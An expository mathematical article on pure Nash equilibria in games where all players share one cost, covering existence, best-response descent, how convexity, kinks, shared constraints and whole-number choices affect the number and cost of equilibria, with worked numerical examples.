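# Pure Nash equilibria in games with a shared convex cost: their number, their cost and their Pareto inefficiency

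## Games in which every player pays the same cost

In a common-cost game, one function C gives a cost for every combination of choices, and every player pays that same cost. All the players want it low, so their interests don't conflict as they do in many of the best-known games. They can still settle on a combination that costs all of them more than another one open to them. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or confused, because each player controls only one of the choices and takes the rest as given.

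Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, call games in which every player pays the same cost "common-interest games", and also use the names "identical interest games" and "common payoff games". A short note on terminology, *Two Game Theory Terms* (2008), defines "common interest game" more narrowly, as a game with a single outcome that every player likes best, so a game with identical payoffs and two outcomes tied for best does not qualify. Most authors use payoffs to be maximised instead of costs. A minus sign turns a payoff into a cost and does not change the equilibria.

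### The basic terms in a two-by-two game

Two hikers have lost each other and have no phone signal. Each can walk to the hut or to the bridge and wait there. They meet after 1 hour if both choose the hut, after 3 hours if both choose the bridge, and after 10 hours if they choose different places. Each hiker's cost is the time they spend apart, so both have the same cost.

| | Second hiker: hut | Second hiker: bridge |
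|---|---|---|
| **First hiker: hut** | 1 | 10 |
| **First hiker: bridge** | 10 | 3 |

The hikers are the players, and hut and bridge are the strategies open to each. A profile lists one strategy for every player, so this game has four profiles, one per cell. In a unilateral move one player changes strategy while all the others stay put: the first hiker moves up or down a column, the second moves along a row. A best response is a player's cheapest strategy given what the others do. A pure Nash equilibrium ("equilibrium" for short) is a profile in which every player already plays a best response, so that no unilateral move makes things cheaper for the player who moves. "Pure" means that players pick a strategy outright instead of randomising. Write x_i for player i's strategy and x_−i for everybody else's. Then the profile x is an equilibrium of a common-cost game when

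C(x_i, x_−i) ≤ C(y_i, x_−i) for every player i and every strategy y_i open to that player.

In a game with conflict the condition looks the same, except that each player has a separate cost function.

Both diagonal cells are pure Nash equilibria. If only one hiker switches from the hut to the bridge, the cost rises from 1 to 10, and if only one switches from the bridge to the hut, it rises from 3 to 10. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either hiker can avoid the long search by joining the other.

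The optimum is the profile with the lowest cost, here (hut, hut). One profile Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good for every player and better for some player. When players' interests conflict, many pairs of profiles are incomparable because one player prefers the first and another the second. When all players have the same cost, a profile with a lower cost always dominates one with a higher cost, so any equilibrium that costs more than the optimum is Pareto-dominated. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the optimum's. It is three in this game, because the hikers' cost at the bridge is three times the optimum.

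*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes a game of this kind. In terms of costs, both players pay 0 if each picks their first strategy and 1 otherwise. Both picking the second strategy is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone neither gains nor loses, and Nash lists it as an example of instability. The hikers' bad equilibrium is much more stable, because switching away from the bridge while the others stay adds seven hours.

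### Two meanings of "cooperative"

The hikers are cooperating in the everyday sense, since they share an objective, but game theorists mostly use the word differently. For Nash, a cooperative game is one whose players can communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces, whereas his own theory assumes that each participant acts without collaboration or communication. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) describes cooperative game theory as the study of how groups of agents generate and share value. That theory adds little to the analysis of a common-cost game, because hikers who could communicate and make enforceable agreements would agree on the hut and have no surplus to divide. Common-cost games are therefore analysed with non-cooperative theory, even though their players share an objective.

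Control theorists and economists study the same kind of problem in "team theory", which Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, trace back to Marschak and Radner. The decision-makers in a team share one expected cost, but each may observe different information and chooses a rule for acting on it. A team-optimal solution has the lowest expected cost over all combinations of rules. A person-by-person optimal solution is one that no member can improve by changing only their own rule, and Yüksel and Saldi treat the term as a synonym for Nash equilibrium. A common-cost game is the special case in which the decision-makers observe nothing.

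### Why an equilibrium always exists

A common-cost game always has a pure equilibrium if it is finite, with finitely many players who each have finitely many strategies. Since there are finitely many strategy profiles, at least one of them, x*, has the lowest cost. No player can lower the cost by moving alone from this optimum, so x* is an equilibrium. Many other games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to switch.

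Finiteness matters only because it guarantees a smallest cost. Suppose two players choose nonnegative numbers x and y, and each has cost 1/(1 + x + y). Either player can always lower the cost by choosing a larger number, so the game has no optimum and no equilibrium. An infinite game is guaranteed a minimum if C is continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded.

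Players can also find an equilibrium by best-response descent, without anyone examining the whole table. They take turns, and each player switches to a strategy that minimizes their cost given the others' current strategies, or keeps the current one if it already does. Every switch strictly lowers C, the cost all players share, so no profile can occur twice. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching must end. At that point no player can lower their cost by changing strategy alone, so the final profile is an equilibrium.

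The argument depends on the shared cost. Karelas and colleagues studied large random two-player games with n strategies per player, in which the players take turns choosing a best response to each other's last choice. When the players' payoffs are independent, the length of the longest loop in which they can get stuck grows in proportion to √n. In common-interest games, payoffs rise strictly along the path until it reaches a pure equilibrium, so the players cannot get stuck in a loop.

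Descent eventually stops, but it may take many steps. Thirty players with two strategies each have more than a billion profiles, and descent might in principle visit a large share of them. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) constructs games, from a class that includes common-cost games, in which the path of best responses leading to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

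Descent also need not reach the optimum. Suppose the first hiker sets out for the hut and the second for the bridge, and one then learns of the other's plan. If the first hiker adjusts, both end up at the bridge, each with cost 3. If the second adjusts, both end up at the hut, each with cost 1. The starting profile and the order of moves together determine which equilibrium descent reaches. For a fixed order, an equilibrium's basin is the set of starting profiles from which descent ends there. If the first hiker always moves first, each of the two equilibria has a basin of two cells.

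### How little an equilibrium guarantees

Every optimum is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be an optimum, because the definition compares it only with outcomes that one player can reach by changing their own choice. In a two-player table, these are the other entries in the same row or column, and an equilibrium is the lowest entry in both. Moving from (bridge, bridge) to (hut, hut) changes both the row and the column, so neither hiker can do it alone.

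As the number of players grows, an equilibrium is compared with a rapidly shrinking share of all profiles. Ten players with five strategies each have 9,765,625 profiles, but a unilateral move from any profile reaches only 40 others, four for each player. An equilibrium has the lowest cost in that group of 41, but some of the millions of profiles outside the group may have a lower cost. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the three-player case as a cube of cells. An equilibrium is the best cell on the three straight lines that run through it. If pairs of players can move together, it must be the best cell on the three slices that run through it, and if all three players can, it must be the best in the whole cube, which makes it an optimum.

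### Convexity in one variable and in several

Some cost functions have a shape that makes a limited comparison go further than this. The usual condition is convexity, and it needs choices that are numbers, such as hours worked or megawatts generated, because it concerns what happens between two choices. Nothing lies between a hut and a bridge. A function f of one number is convex if, for any two points x and y and any weight θ from 0 to 1,

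f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y).

The left side is the height of the graph at a point between x and y, and the right side is the height of the chord at the same point. As the textbook appendix *Convex Functions* explains, the chord lies above the graph. For f(x) = x² and the points −1 and 3, the graph has height 1 at the midpoint and the chord has height 5.

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. Suppose instead that the function is lower at some distant point than at a local minimum. The chord from the local minimum to that point slopes downwards, and the graph never rises above the chord, so the function must also be lower at points arbitrarily close to the local minimum, which is a contradiction.

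With several players, C depends on several numbers and can be convex in two senses. It is jointly convex if the convexity inequality holds for all profiles x and y, even if they differ in every player's number. It is separately convex if it is convex in each player's own number while the other players' numbers stay fixed. Joint convexity implies separate convexity, but not the other way round.

If C is the height of a piece of ground, one player chooses the east-west position and the other the north-south position. Separate convexity restricts only walks due east or due north, where the ground never falls again once it has started to rise. Joint convexity extends this restriction to every straight walk, including diagonals. Separately convex ground can therefore have low corners in the south-west and north-east with a ridge between them.

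The cost C(x, y) = x² + y² + bxy, where b is a constant, shows the difference between separate and joint convexity. C is separately convex for every b, because it is an upward-curving parabola in x alone and in y alone. Along the diagonal y = −x it equals (2 − b)x², which curves upward for b = 1 and downward for b = 3. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* tests for joint convexity by checking that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives non-negative curvature in every direction. For two variables, this requires both players' own second derivatives to be non-negative and their product to be at least the square of the mixed derivative. Here that means 4 ≥ b², so C is jointly convex exactly when −2 ≤ b ≤ 2. The mixed derivative measures how much one player's choice changes the other's marginal cost, and joint convexity fails when this interaction is too strong relative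 to the players' own curvatures.

The hikers' game also has a cost that is separately convex but not jointly convex, once its strategies are written as probabilities. Suppose the first hiker goes to the hut with probability p and the second, independently, with probability q. The expected cost is 3 + 7p + 7q − 16pq. Nash observed that expected payoffs are always linear in each player's own probabilities, so the cost is linear, and therefore convex, in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p. But as p and q rise together from 0 to 1, the cost goes from 3 to 6 at the halfway point and then down to 1, while the straight line between the endpoints has height 2 at the halfway point. Both meeting places remain equilibria.

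### Potential games

Potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, make results about common-cost games much more widely applicable. Players in a potential game may have different costs, but there is a single function P, the potential, such that whenever one player alone changes strategy, the change in P equals the change in that player's own cost. A common-cost game is the standard example, with P = C.

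*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) restates the theorem that a potential game has the same equilibria as the common-cost game with the same players and strategies in which every player's cost is the potential P. The equilibria are the same because a unilateral move lowers the mover's cost exactly when it lowers P. The existence of equilibria and the termination of best-response descent also carry over from the common-cost game. The same results hold for a game with an ordinal potential, where the changes in the mover's cost and in P need only have the same sign.

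The quality of the equilibria does not carry over, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Each of two suspects either stays silent or confesses. Whatever the other does, confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence by one year and lengthens the other's by three.

| Profile | First suspect's years | Second suspect's years | Total | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the first confesses | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
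| Only the second confesses | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both confess | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Each confession lowers the potential by one, as the definition requires, and the only equilibrium is for both suspects to confess. This profile is optimal in the common-cost game, where each suspect's cost equals the potential. In the original game, it has the highest total cost of the four profiles, and joint silence Pareto-dominates it.

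Candogan and colleagues explain the reversal. Each suspect's sentence is the potential plus an amount that depends only on what the other suspect does. This amount is minus one year if the other stays silent and plus three if the other confesses. Neither suspect can influence their own extra amount, so it does not affect their choices, but it has a large effect on their welfare. Candogan and colleagues call such terms nonstrategic. They prove that changing only a game's nonstrategic terms can make its pure equilibria coincide exactly with its Pareto-optimal profiles, so the location of the equilibria does not determine how good they are.

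Ratios are even less reliable, because adding a constant to a potential gives another valid potential. Adding 7 to every cell of the hikers' table leaves the equilibria unchanged but lowers the ratio between their values from 3 to 1.25. A theorem about where pure equilibria lie, or how many there are, therefore holds for every potential game if it holds for common-cost games, but a bound on their cost needs a separate argument that relates the potential to the players' actual costs.

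## When convexity leaves only one equilibrium cost

Every local minimum of a jointly convex cost is also a global one, but an equilibrium need not be a local minimum. If C is again the height of a piece of ground, the ground at an equilibrium might still slope down to the north-east, a direction in which neither player can move alone. When C is jointly convex, this can happen only at a kink or at a boundary that runs diagonally. If there is neither, every equilibrium is an optimum.

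### The theorem and its proof

Suppose each player i chooses x_i, a number or a list of numbers, from a convex set X_i (an interval, if x_i is a number), and X_i doesn't depend on the other players' choices. Suppose also that the shared cost C is differentiable and jointly convex in all players' choices. Then every equilibrium is an optimum. Every optimum of a common-cost game is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria are exactly the optima and all have the same cost.

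For the proof, take an equilibrium x and any other profile y. Let player i alone move a small fraction t of the way from x_i to y_i. The point in between belongs to X_i because X_i is convex, and the move does not lower the cost because x is an equilibrium. Dividing the change in cost by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

∂_iC(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ 0,

where ∂_iC(x) is the derivative of C in player i's own number. Each player contributes one such inequality, and together they add up to

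Σ_i ∂_iC(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ 0.

For a differentiable function this sum is the slope of C at x when all players set off towards y at once. The graph of a convex function never lies below its tangents, so

C(y) ≥ C(x) + Σ_i ∂_iC(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ C(x).

Since y could be any profile, x is an optimum.

The adding-up step is the most important one, and it relies on two premises besides convexity. Differentiability makes the slope of a joint move equal to the sum of the slopes of the individual moves. Because the sets X_i are independent, each player can make their part of the move to y without the others moving.

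By the theorem, all equilibria have the same cost, but they can be different profiles. Let two players choose any numbers x and y, with C = (x + y − 2)², so they should supply two units in total, and it does not matter who supplies them. Every profile with x + y = 2 is an equilibrium with cost 0. Under the theorem's assumptions, the equilibria always form a convex set, because they all minimize C and the cost at a point between two minimizers can't exceed their common cost. If C is strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies strictly below every chord, a point between two minimizers would have a lower cost than both, so there is at most one equilibrium. Having several equilibria matters when players choose simultaneously. In the example, the first player may have the equilibrium (0, 2) in mind and the second (2, 0). Both then supply nothing, and each has a cost of 4.

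Convexity is also slightly stronger than the conclusion requires. Equilibria and optima depend only on how C ranks the profiles by cost, so a strictly increasing rescaling of C changes neither. For example, the cost 1 − exp(−x² − y²) is not convex, because it flattens out far from the origin, but it ranks all profiles as x² + y² does, so (0, 0) is its only equilibrium.

### Teams with private information

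Roy Radner proved a version of this theorem in 1962 for teams, in which each member chooses a rule for acting on a private signal. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018) list the conditions in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*. The cost must be convex and differentiable in the members' actions, and the expected cost must have a finite lower limit and stay finite under small changes to the rules in question. Those rules are then optimal for the whole team if they are stationary, meaning that for each member, given their own signal, the expected derivative of the cost with respect to their own action is zero.

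The proof is the same as before. When member i deviates from their rule, the size of the deviation can depend only on their own signal. The expected derivative of the cost with respect to i's action is zero for every value of that signal, so the derivative times the deviation also averages to zero. Summing over the members shows that the expected cost has slope zero in the direction of any other set of rules. Because the expected cost is convex, no other set of rules can lower it.

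Suppose two plants of one company adjust their output to a change in demand. The change is the sum of two independent parts, s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Manager 1 sees only s₁ and adjusts output by x, manager 2 sees only s₂ and adjusts by y, and the company's cost is (x + y − s₁ − s₂)² + x² + y². Manager 1's stationarity condition is 2(x + E[y] − s₁) + 2x = 0, where E[y] is manager 2's average adjustment. Taking expectations of this condition and of manager 2's shows that both average adjustments are zero, so x = s₁/2 and y = s₂/2. The expected cost is 1. If both managers saw both signals, each would adjust by a third of the total change, and the expected cost would be 2/3. The difference of 1/3 is due to the managers' separate information and not to a failure of coordination, because by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules based on the same information has a lower expected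 cost.

Krainak, Speyer and Marcus (1982), in *Static team problems*, relaxed Radner's hypotheses. One of the conditions that can replace them, given by Yüksel and Saldi, is that for each member the derivative of the cost times any deviation has a finite expectation, so that the terms can be added up. The relaxed theorem covers a cost that is the exponential of a quadratic function. Taking the exponential would be one of the harmless rescalings above if there were no uncertainty, but under uncertainty it changes the problem by giving bad outcomes more weight in the average. Krainak and colleagues showed that if the signals and the unknown quantities are jointly Gaussian, rules that are a linear function of the signal plus a constant are still optimal.

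These results concern static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. Hans Witsenhausen found a way to turn many dynamic teams into equivalent static ones. As Yüksel and Saldi describe it, the method multiplies the original cost by the probability densities of the observations, which depend on earlier actions. The product may not be convex even if the original cost is, so Radner's theorem may not apply to the static version.

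The theorem can also fail for a team with infinitely many members. Suppose each of N members chooses a number, and the shared cost is the average of the squares. If all of them choose 1, a member who switches to 0 lowers the cost by 1/N. For every finite N, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. When the number of members is infinite and the cost is the long-run average, one member's switch changes nothing, so all choosing 1 is an equilibrium. The derivative with respect to each member's choice is zero, so adding the derivatives does not show that the cost would fall if everyone switched. Sanjari and Yüksel therefore solve the team problem for N members and let N grow. They give conditions, such as uniform convergence of the members' optimal rules, under which the limiting rules are optimal for the infinite team.

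### Mediators and conflicting targets

Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, extended the conclusion to correlated equilibria. In this setting, a mediator draws a profile at random from a distribution the players know and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can lower their expected cost by departing from what they are told. The mediator could always send the two hikers to the bridge, or toss a coin to send both to the bridge or both to the hut. In either case, neither hiker would gain by going elsewhere.

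If the shared cost is smooth, convex and bounded, and the strategy sets are convex, the profiles a mediator draws in a correlated equilibrium are optimal with probability one. The players' inequalities now hold on average over the mediator's draws, and adding them as before shows that the average cost is no higher than C(y) for any profile y. If the cost is strictly convex and the strategy sets are also compact, there is just one correlated equilibrium, and it involves no randomness. Neyman states all this for potential games, with the potential in place of C. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2023), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, prove a counterpart for games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the others. If such a game has a convex potential, its equilibria all give the same costs.

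In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study players who each report a number, or a point in space, from a compact convex set. A rule combines the reports into a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, and each player's cost is the squared distance between the result and their own target. The costs differ between players, but the game has a convex and differentiable potential. By Neyman's theorem, its pure equilibria are the minima of the potential, so there is either one pure equilibrium or infinitely many.

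Suppose two players report numbers from 0 to 1, the rule takes the average, and the targets are 0.4 and 0.8. Honest reports would give 0.6. The player with the lower target does better by reporting less, and the other by reporting more, until they reach the only equilibrium, where the reports are 0 and 1 and the average is 0.5. If both targets are 0.5, the players have a common cost, and any two reports that average 0.5 are an equilibrium with cost 0. Li and colleagues prove that when all the targets differ, at most one player's report lies in the interior of the permitted set at any pure equilibrium. The others exaggerate as far as the set allows. The result that there is either one equilibrium or infinitely many depends on convex strategy sets, and it no longer holds if players must pick from a finite list.

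### A kink in the shared cost

Now let the cost be convex but not differentiable:

C(x, y) = 4|x − y| + (x + y − 2)²,

where both players may choose any number. They should again supply two units between them, and every unit of difference between their contributions costs four. Both terms are jointly convex, so C is too. The optimum is (1, 1), with cost 0.

Suppose both players choose the same number t, and player 1 then changes their choice by u. The cost changes by 4|u| + 4(t − 1)u + u². If t lies between 0 and 2, the middle term can't outweigh the first, so the cost can't fall. Every profile (t, t) with t from 0 to 2 is therefore an equilibrium. Its cost is 4(t − 1)², which ranges from 0 at (1, 1) to 4 at (0, 0) and (2, 2). There are no other equilibria. Away from the diagonal the cost is differentiable, and the two players' derivatives, 2(x + y − 2) + 4 and 2(x + y − 2) − 4, can't both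 be zero.

At (0, 0), if one player starts to contribute alone, the shortfall part of the cost falls by 4 per unit and the difference part rises by 4 per unit, so the slope is zero. If both start to contribute together, no difference arises and the cost falls at a rate of 8. The proof breaks down here because the individual slopes add up to 0 while the slope of the joint move is −8.

Replacing 4|x − y| with 4(x − y)² removes the kink, and (1, 1) becomes the only equilibrium. Best-response descent then converges to it. From (0, 0), player 1 moves to 0.4, player 2 to 0.64 and player 1 to 0.784. Each move lands 40 per cent of the way from the other player's number to 1. The players get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium but, unlike in a finite game, never reach it.

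Differentiability is less reassuring when it comes from slightly rounding off a kink. If 4√((x − y)² + ε²) replaces 4|x − y|, the cost is differentiable for every ε > 0 and (1, 1) is the only equilibrium. But with ε = 0.01, a player's best move from (0.5, 0.5) is only about 0.006 and lowers a cost of about 1 by about 0.005, so players who ignore gains of that size will stay there.

Strict convexity does not guarantee a single equilibrium cost either. Written as a cost, an example by Krishnan K.S. and colleagues is |x + y| + 0.1(x² + y²). This is strictly convex, and its only optimum is (0, 0), with cost 0. They point out that (4, −4) is also an equilibrium, and that best responses lead there if player 1 starts at 4. That equilibrium costs 3.2. By the calculation above, (a, −a) is an equilibrium for every a from −5 to 5, so the worst equilibrium costs 5.

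The quadratic term in that example is a regulariser, a small strictly convex addition meant to single out one solution. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that it leaves only one optimum, and that this optimum is an approximate equilibrium of the game without the regulariser. However, it leaves only one equilibrium only if the common part of the cost is differentiable. With a weight of λ instead of 0.1, the equilibria run from a = −1/(2λ) to a = 1/(2λ). Increasing λ shortens this range but never reduces it to a point.

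In the games of Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, each player has a share in a common benefit plus a private term that depends only on their own choice. The private terms may have kinks, for instance because people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Every equilibrium still optimises the potential as long as everything is concave (convex, in terms of costs) and the common part is differentiable. This is because when a term in x alone is added to a term in y alone, the slope in any joint direction is the sum of the individual slopes, even at a kink. For example, if C = |x| + |y| + (x + y − 2)², the equilibria are the profiles with x + y = 1.5 in which neither number is negative, and all of them cost 1.75, the minimum. Equilibria can fail to minimise the cost when a kink runs diagonally, so that two players have to move together to stay on it.

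This difference also determines which methods find the optimum. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that when there is a regulariser and the common part is differentiable, players who take turns choosing best responses converge to the unique equilibrium. For the other cases, they propose a method in which a coordinator repeatedly replaces the potential with a simpler function that touches it at the current profile, then optimises that function over all players' choices at once. They prove that this method converges to the optimum even if the common part has kinks, but it no longer relies only on unilateral moves.

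### A constraint that the players share

In the theorem each player's options stay the same whatever the others do. Suppose instead that two players choose x and y, share the cost C = x² + y², and must satisfy x + y ≥ 2. The cost is differentiable and strictly convex, and the permitted profiles form a convex set, but player 1 must choose x ≥ 2 − y, so their options depend on player 2's choice. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a permitted profile from which no player can lower their cost by changing their own choice while keeping the profile permitted. Feinstein, Hey and Rudloff (2024) call these shared constraint games in *Approximating the set of Nash equilibria for convex games*. An ordinary game is the special case in which the permitted profiles form a box.

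Given y, player 1's best choice is 2 − y, or 0 if y is more than 2. The same holds for player 2 given x, so every profile with x + y = 2 and x, y ≥ 0 is an equilibrium. These equilibria have costs from 2 to 4.

| Equilibrium | Shared cost | Saving rate if player 1 could cut back | Saving rate if player 2 could cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

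At (0.5, 1.5), both players would gain if player 2 supplied a little less and player 1 a little more. Player 2 can't supply less alone, because the total would fall below 2, and player 1 has no reason to supply more alone, because that only adds to the cost. The proof again fails at the adding-up step, because the players can move to (1, 1) together but player 2 can't make their half of the move alone. The last two columns of the table show how much each player would gain, per unit, from a slightly looser constraint. These rates are equal only at the optimum. An equilibrium at which they are equal is called a normalised or variational equilibrium.

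A shared constraint is in effect a very steep diagonal kink. Suppose the constraint is replaced by a charge of K for every unit by which x + y falls short of 2. If K is at least 4, the equilibria are the same as under the constraint. If K is 3, the only equilibria that remain are those in which neither player supplies more than 1.5. If K is 2, only (1, 1) remains.

Since the equilibria no longer share one cost, it is useful to know all of them. Feinstein and colleagues characterise them using a multi-objective problem for each player. Player i's problem is to minimise player i's cost, every other player's choice, and the negative of every other player's choice. Any change in another player's choice makes one of these objectives worse, so a profile can be dominated only by one that differs in player i's choice alone. The Pareto-optimal profiles are therefore those in which player i plays a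 best response, and the equilibria are the profiles that are Pareto-optimal in every player's problem. For jointly convex costs and linear shared constraints on a bounded region, their algorithm computes a set of profiles that contains every equilibrium and in which no player can save more than a chosen small amount by moving alone.

Constraints can also divide the permitted profiles into pieces. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, study shared constraints that leave each player a convex set of options whatever the others choose, although the set of permitted profiles need not be convex. Gérard Debreu's 1952 existence theorem assumes that every player always has a permitted response, and J. B. Rosen's 1965 theorem assumes that the permitted profiles form a convex set. Instead of either assumption, Jordan and Kamgarpour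 require that each player, at any point on the boundary, can move in a direction that relaxes all the constraints that bind there.

In one of Jordan and Kamgarpour's examples, both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the product (x − ½)(y − ½) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The permitted profiles form two separate strips, one with both numbers below ½ and one with both above. The example leaves the costs open, so suppose each player's cost is x + y. Neither player can move between the strips alone, so a lowest-cost profile in each strip is an equilibrium, with a cost of about 0.32 in the lower strip and about 1.19 in the upper one. A common-cost game with a compact set of permitted profiles has an equilibrium even if that set is in separate pieces, so for such games the division into pieces matters more than the existence theorem.

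Jordan and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm for potential games with such constraints. Every player follows the gradient of their own payoff plus a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the profile approaches the edge of the permitted set. If the players start from a permitted profile, they reach an equilibrium up to an error ε in a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to 1/ε³. Finding a permitted starting profile can itself be NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

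Their guarantee covers reaching an equilibrium but not its cost. When the permitted profiles form a convex set, the barrier also favours low-cost equilibria. In the game with x + y ≥ 2, the cost with a barrier is x² + y² − η log(x + y − 2) for some small η. This cost is differentiable and strictly convex, and every equilibrium lies strictly inside the permitted set, where small moves in all directions are possible. The theorem's argument therefore applies again, and there is only one equilibrium, which for η = 0.1 is close to (1.02, 1.02). As η shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the optimum (1, 1). With two separate strips, a barrier can't achieve this because each strip keeps its own equilibrium.

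### Convexity in each player's own choice only

The remaining premise is joint convexity. If C is differentiable but only separately convex, and each player may choose any real number, then a player's choice is a best response exactly when the derivative of C with respect to that choice is zero. The equilibria are therefore the points where all these derivatives are zero, which include any saddle points and local minima as well as the optima.

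The cost x² + y² + bxy from the previous section is jointly convex when b lies between −2 and 2. Suppose both players choose numbers from −1 to 1. The best response to y is then −by/2, or the nearest endpoint if −by/2 lies outside the interval. For b = 1 the only equilibrium is (0, 0), and each move in best-response descent halves the distance to it. For b = 3 the profile (0, 0) is still an equilibrium, with cost 0, but if the players start near it, each move is one and a half times as large as the one before, until they reach (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These are also equilibria, each with cost −1. For b = 2 every profile (a, −a) is an equilibrium with cost 0.

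A cost with the same defect and no interval to confine the players comes from Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*:

C(x, y) = (x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)².

For fixed y, this is an upward-curving parabola in x, and for fixed x it is one in y. The best response to y is x = 2y/(1 + y²), and by symmetry the best response to x is y = 2x/(1 + x²). Both equations hold only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the cost is 0, and at (0, 0), where it is 2.

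The equilibrium at (0, 0) is not a local minimum of the cost. If both players move to 0.1, the cost falls to about 1.96, and it keeps falling as they move together to (1, 1). If one moves to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, it rises to about 2.12. At (0, 0) each player's own second derivative is 4 and the mixed derivative is −8. The product of the own derivatives, 16, is less than the square of the mixed derivative, 64, so the cost is not jointly convex. If player 1 moves first, descent ends at (0, 0) only when player 2 starts at exactly 0. If player 2 starts at 0.1 instead, the successive choices are about 0.20, 0.38, 0.67, 0.92 and 0.997.

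Bad equilibria of separately convex costs can be much more stable than that. Chao and Etesami add the term exp(−(y − 1)²) to the same cost, which raises it near y = 1. The new cost is still convex in each player's own choice, and it again has three equilibria. One lies very close to (−1, −1) and is the optimum, with a cost of about 0.018. Another, near (0.13, 0.07), is a saddle point with a cost of about 2.4. The third, (1, 1), is a local minimum with cost 1, more than fifty times the optimum. Any small joint move from (1, 1) raises the cost. Its basin is also large, since descent ends there if player 1 moves first and player 2 starts anywhere between 0.07 and 1.

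Chao and Etesami assume a condition weaker than strong convexity in each player's own choice. The square of each player's own derivative must be at least a fixed multiple of what that player could still save by moving alone. Under this condition, any profile where every player's own derivative is zero is an equilibrium. They prove that gradient steps by one player at a time, if they stay bounded, converge to the set of equilibria. Both of their example costs meet the condition, so the convergence result does not distinguish an equilibrium with cost 1 from one with cost 0.018.

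## Convex costs when choices are whole numbers

The theorem for real-valued choices relies on players being able to make arbitrarily small moves. A player who decides how many machines to buy or how many people to hire must move by at least one whole unit, which can raise the cost even where a tenth of a unit would have lowered it.

Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, gives an example with two players. Written as a cost, it is

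C(x, y) = x² + y² − xy − x/3 − y/2,

which is smooth and strictly convex. If each player may choose any number from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is the point where both players' derivatives are zero, so that 2x − y = 1/3 and 2y − x = 1/2. The solution is (7/18, 4/9), with a cost of about −0.18. If each player must choose either 0 or 1, four profiles remain.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 0 | 1/2 |
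| **x = 1** | 2/3 | 1/6 |

When the players must choose whole numbers, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria, and (1, 1) costs more. If only one player moves away from (1, 1), the cost rises to at least 1/2, although both would gain by moving to (0, 0) together. The cost formula is the same as before, so the extra equilibrium exists only because choices are restricted to whole numbers.

### A game with five equilibria

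In the pair game, two players each supply a whole number of items from 0 to 6, and both pay

C(x, y) = 4 + 10(x − y)² + (x + y − 6)².

The players should supply six items in total, split equally, and an unequal split counts ten times as much as a wrong total. The fixed charge of 4 keeps every cost positive. The table shows all 49 profiles, with the equilibria in bold.

| | y = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
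|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 40 | 39 | 60 | 103 | 168 | 255 | 364 |
| 1 | 39 | **20** | 23 | 48 | 95 | 164 | 255 |
| 2 | 60 | 23 | **8** | 15 | 44 | 95 | 168 |
| 3 | 103 | 48 | 15 | **4** | 15 | 48 | 103 |
| 4 | 168 | 95 | 44 | 15 | **8** | 23 | 60 |
| 5 | 255 | 164 | 95 | 48 | 23 | **20** | 39 |
| 6 | 364 | 255 | 168 | 103 | 60 | 39 | 40 |

For a fixed y, the cost is a parabola in x that is lowest at x = (9y + 6)/11, so player 1's best response is the nearest whole number. As y runs from 0 to 6, the lowest points are about 0.55, 1.36, 2.18, 3, 3.82, 4.64 and 5.45, so the best responses are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Player 2 has the same best responses by symmetry. At an equilibrium each number is the best response to the other, so the only equilibria are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), with costs 20, 8, 4, 8 and 20.

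If the players could choose any real numbers, (3, 3) would be the only equilibrium, because the cost is differentiable and strictly convex. Starting from (1, 1), player 1 would move to 1.36, player 2 would then move to 1.66, and each further move would close two elevenths of the remaining gap to 3. With whole numbers, player 1's ideal choice of 1.36 rounds to 1, so neither player moves. Moving to 2 alone would cut the charge for the wrong total from 16 to 9 but add a mismatch charge of 10. If both players moved to 2, the cost would fall from 20 to 8.

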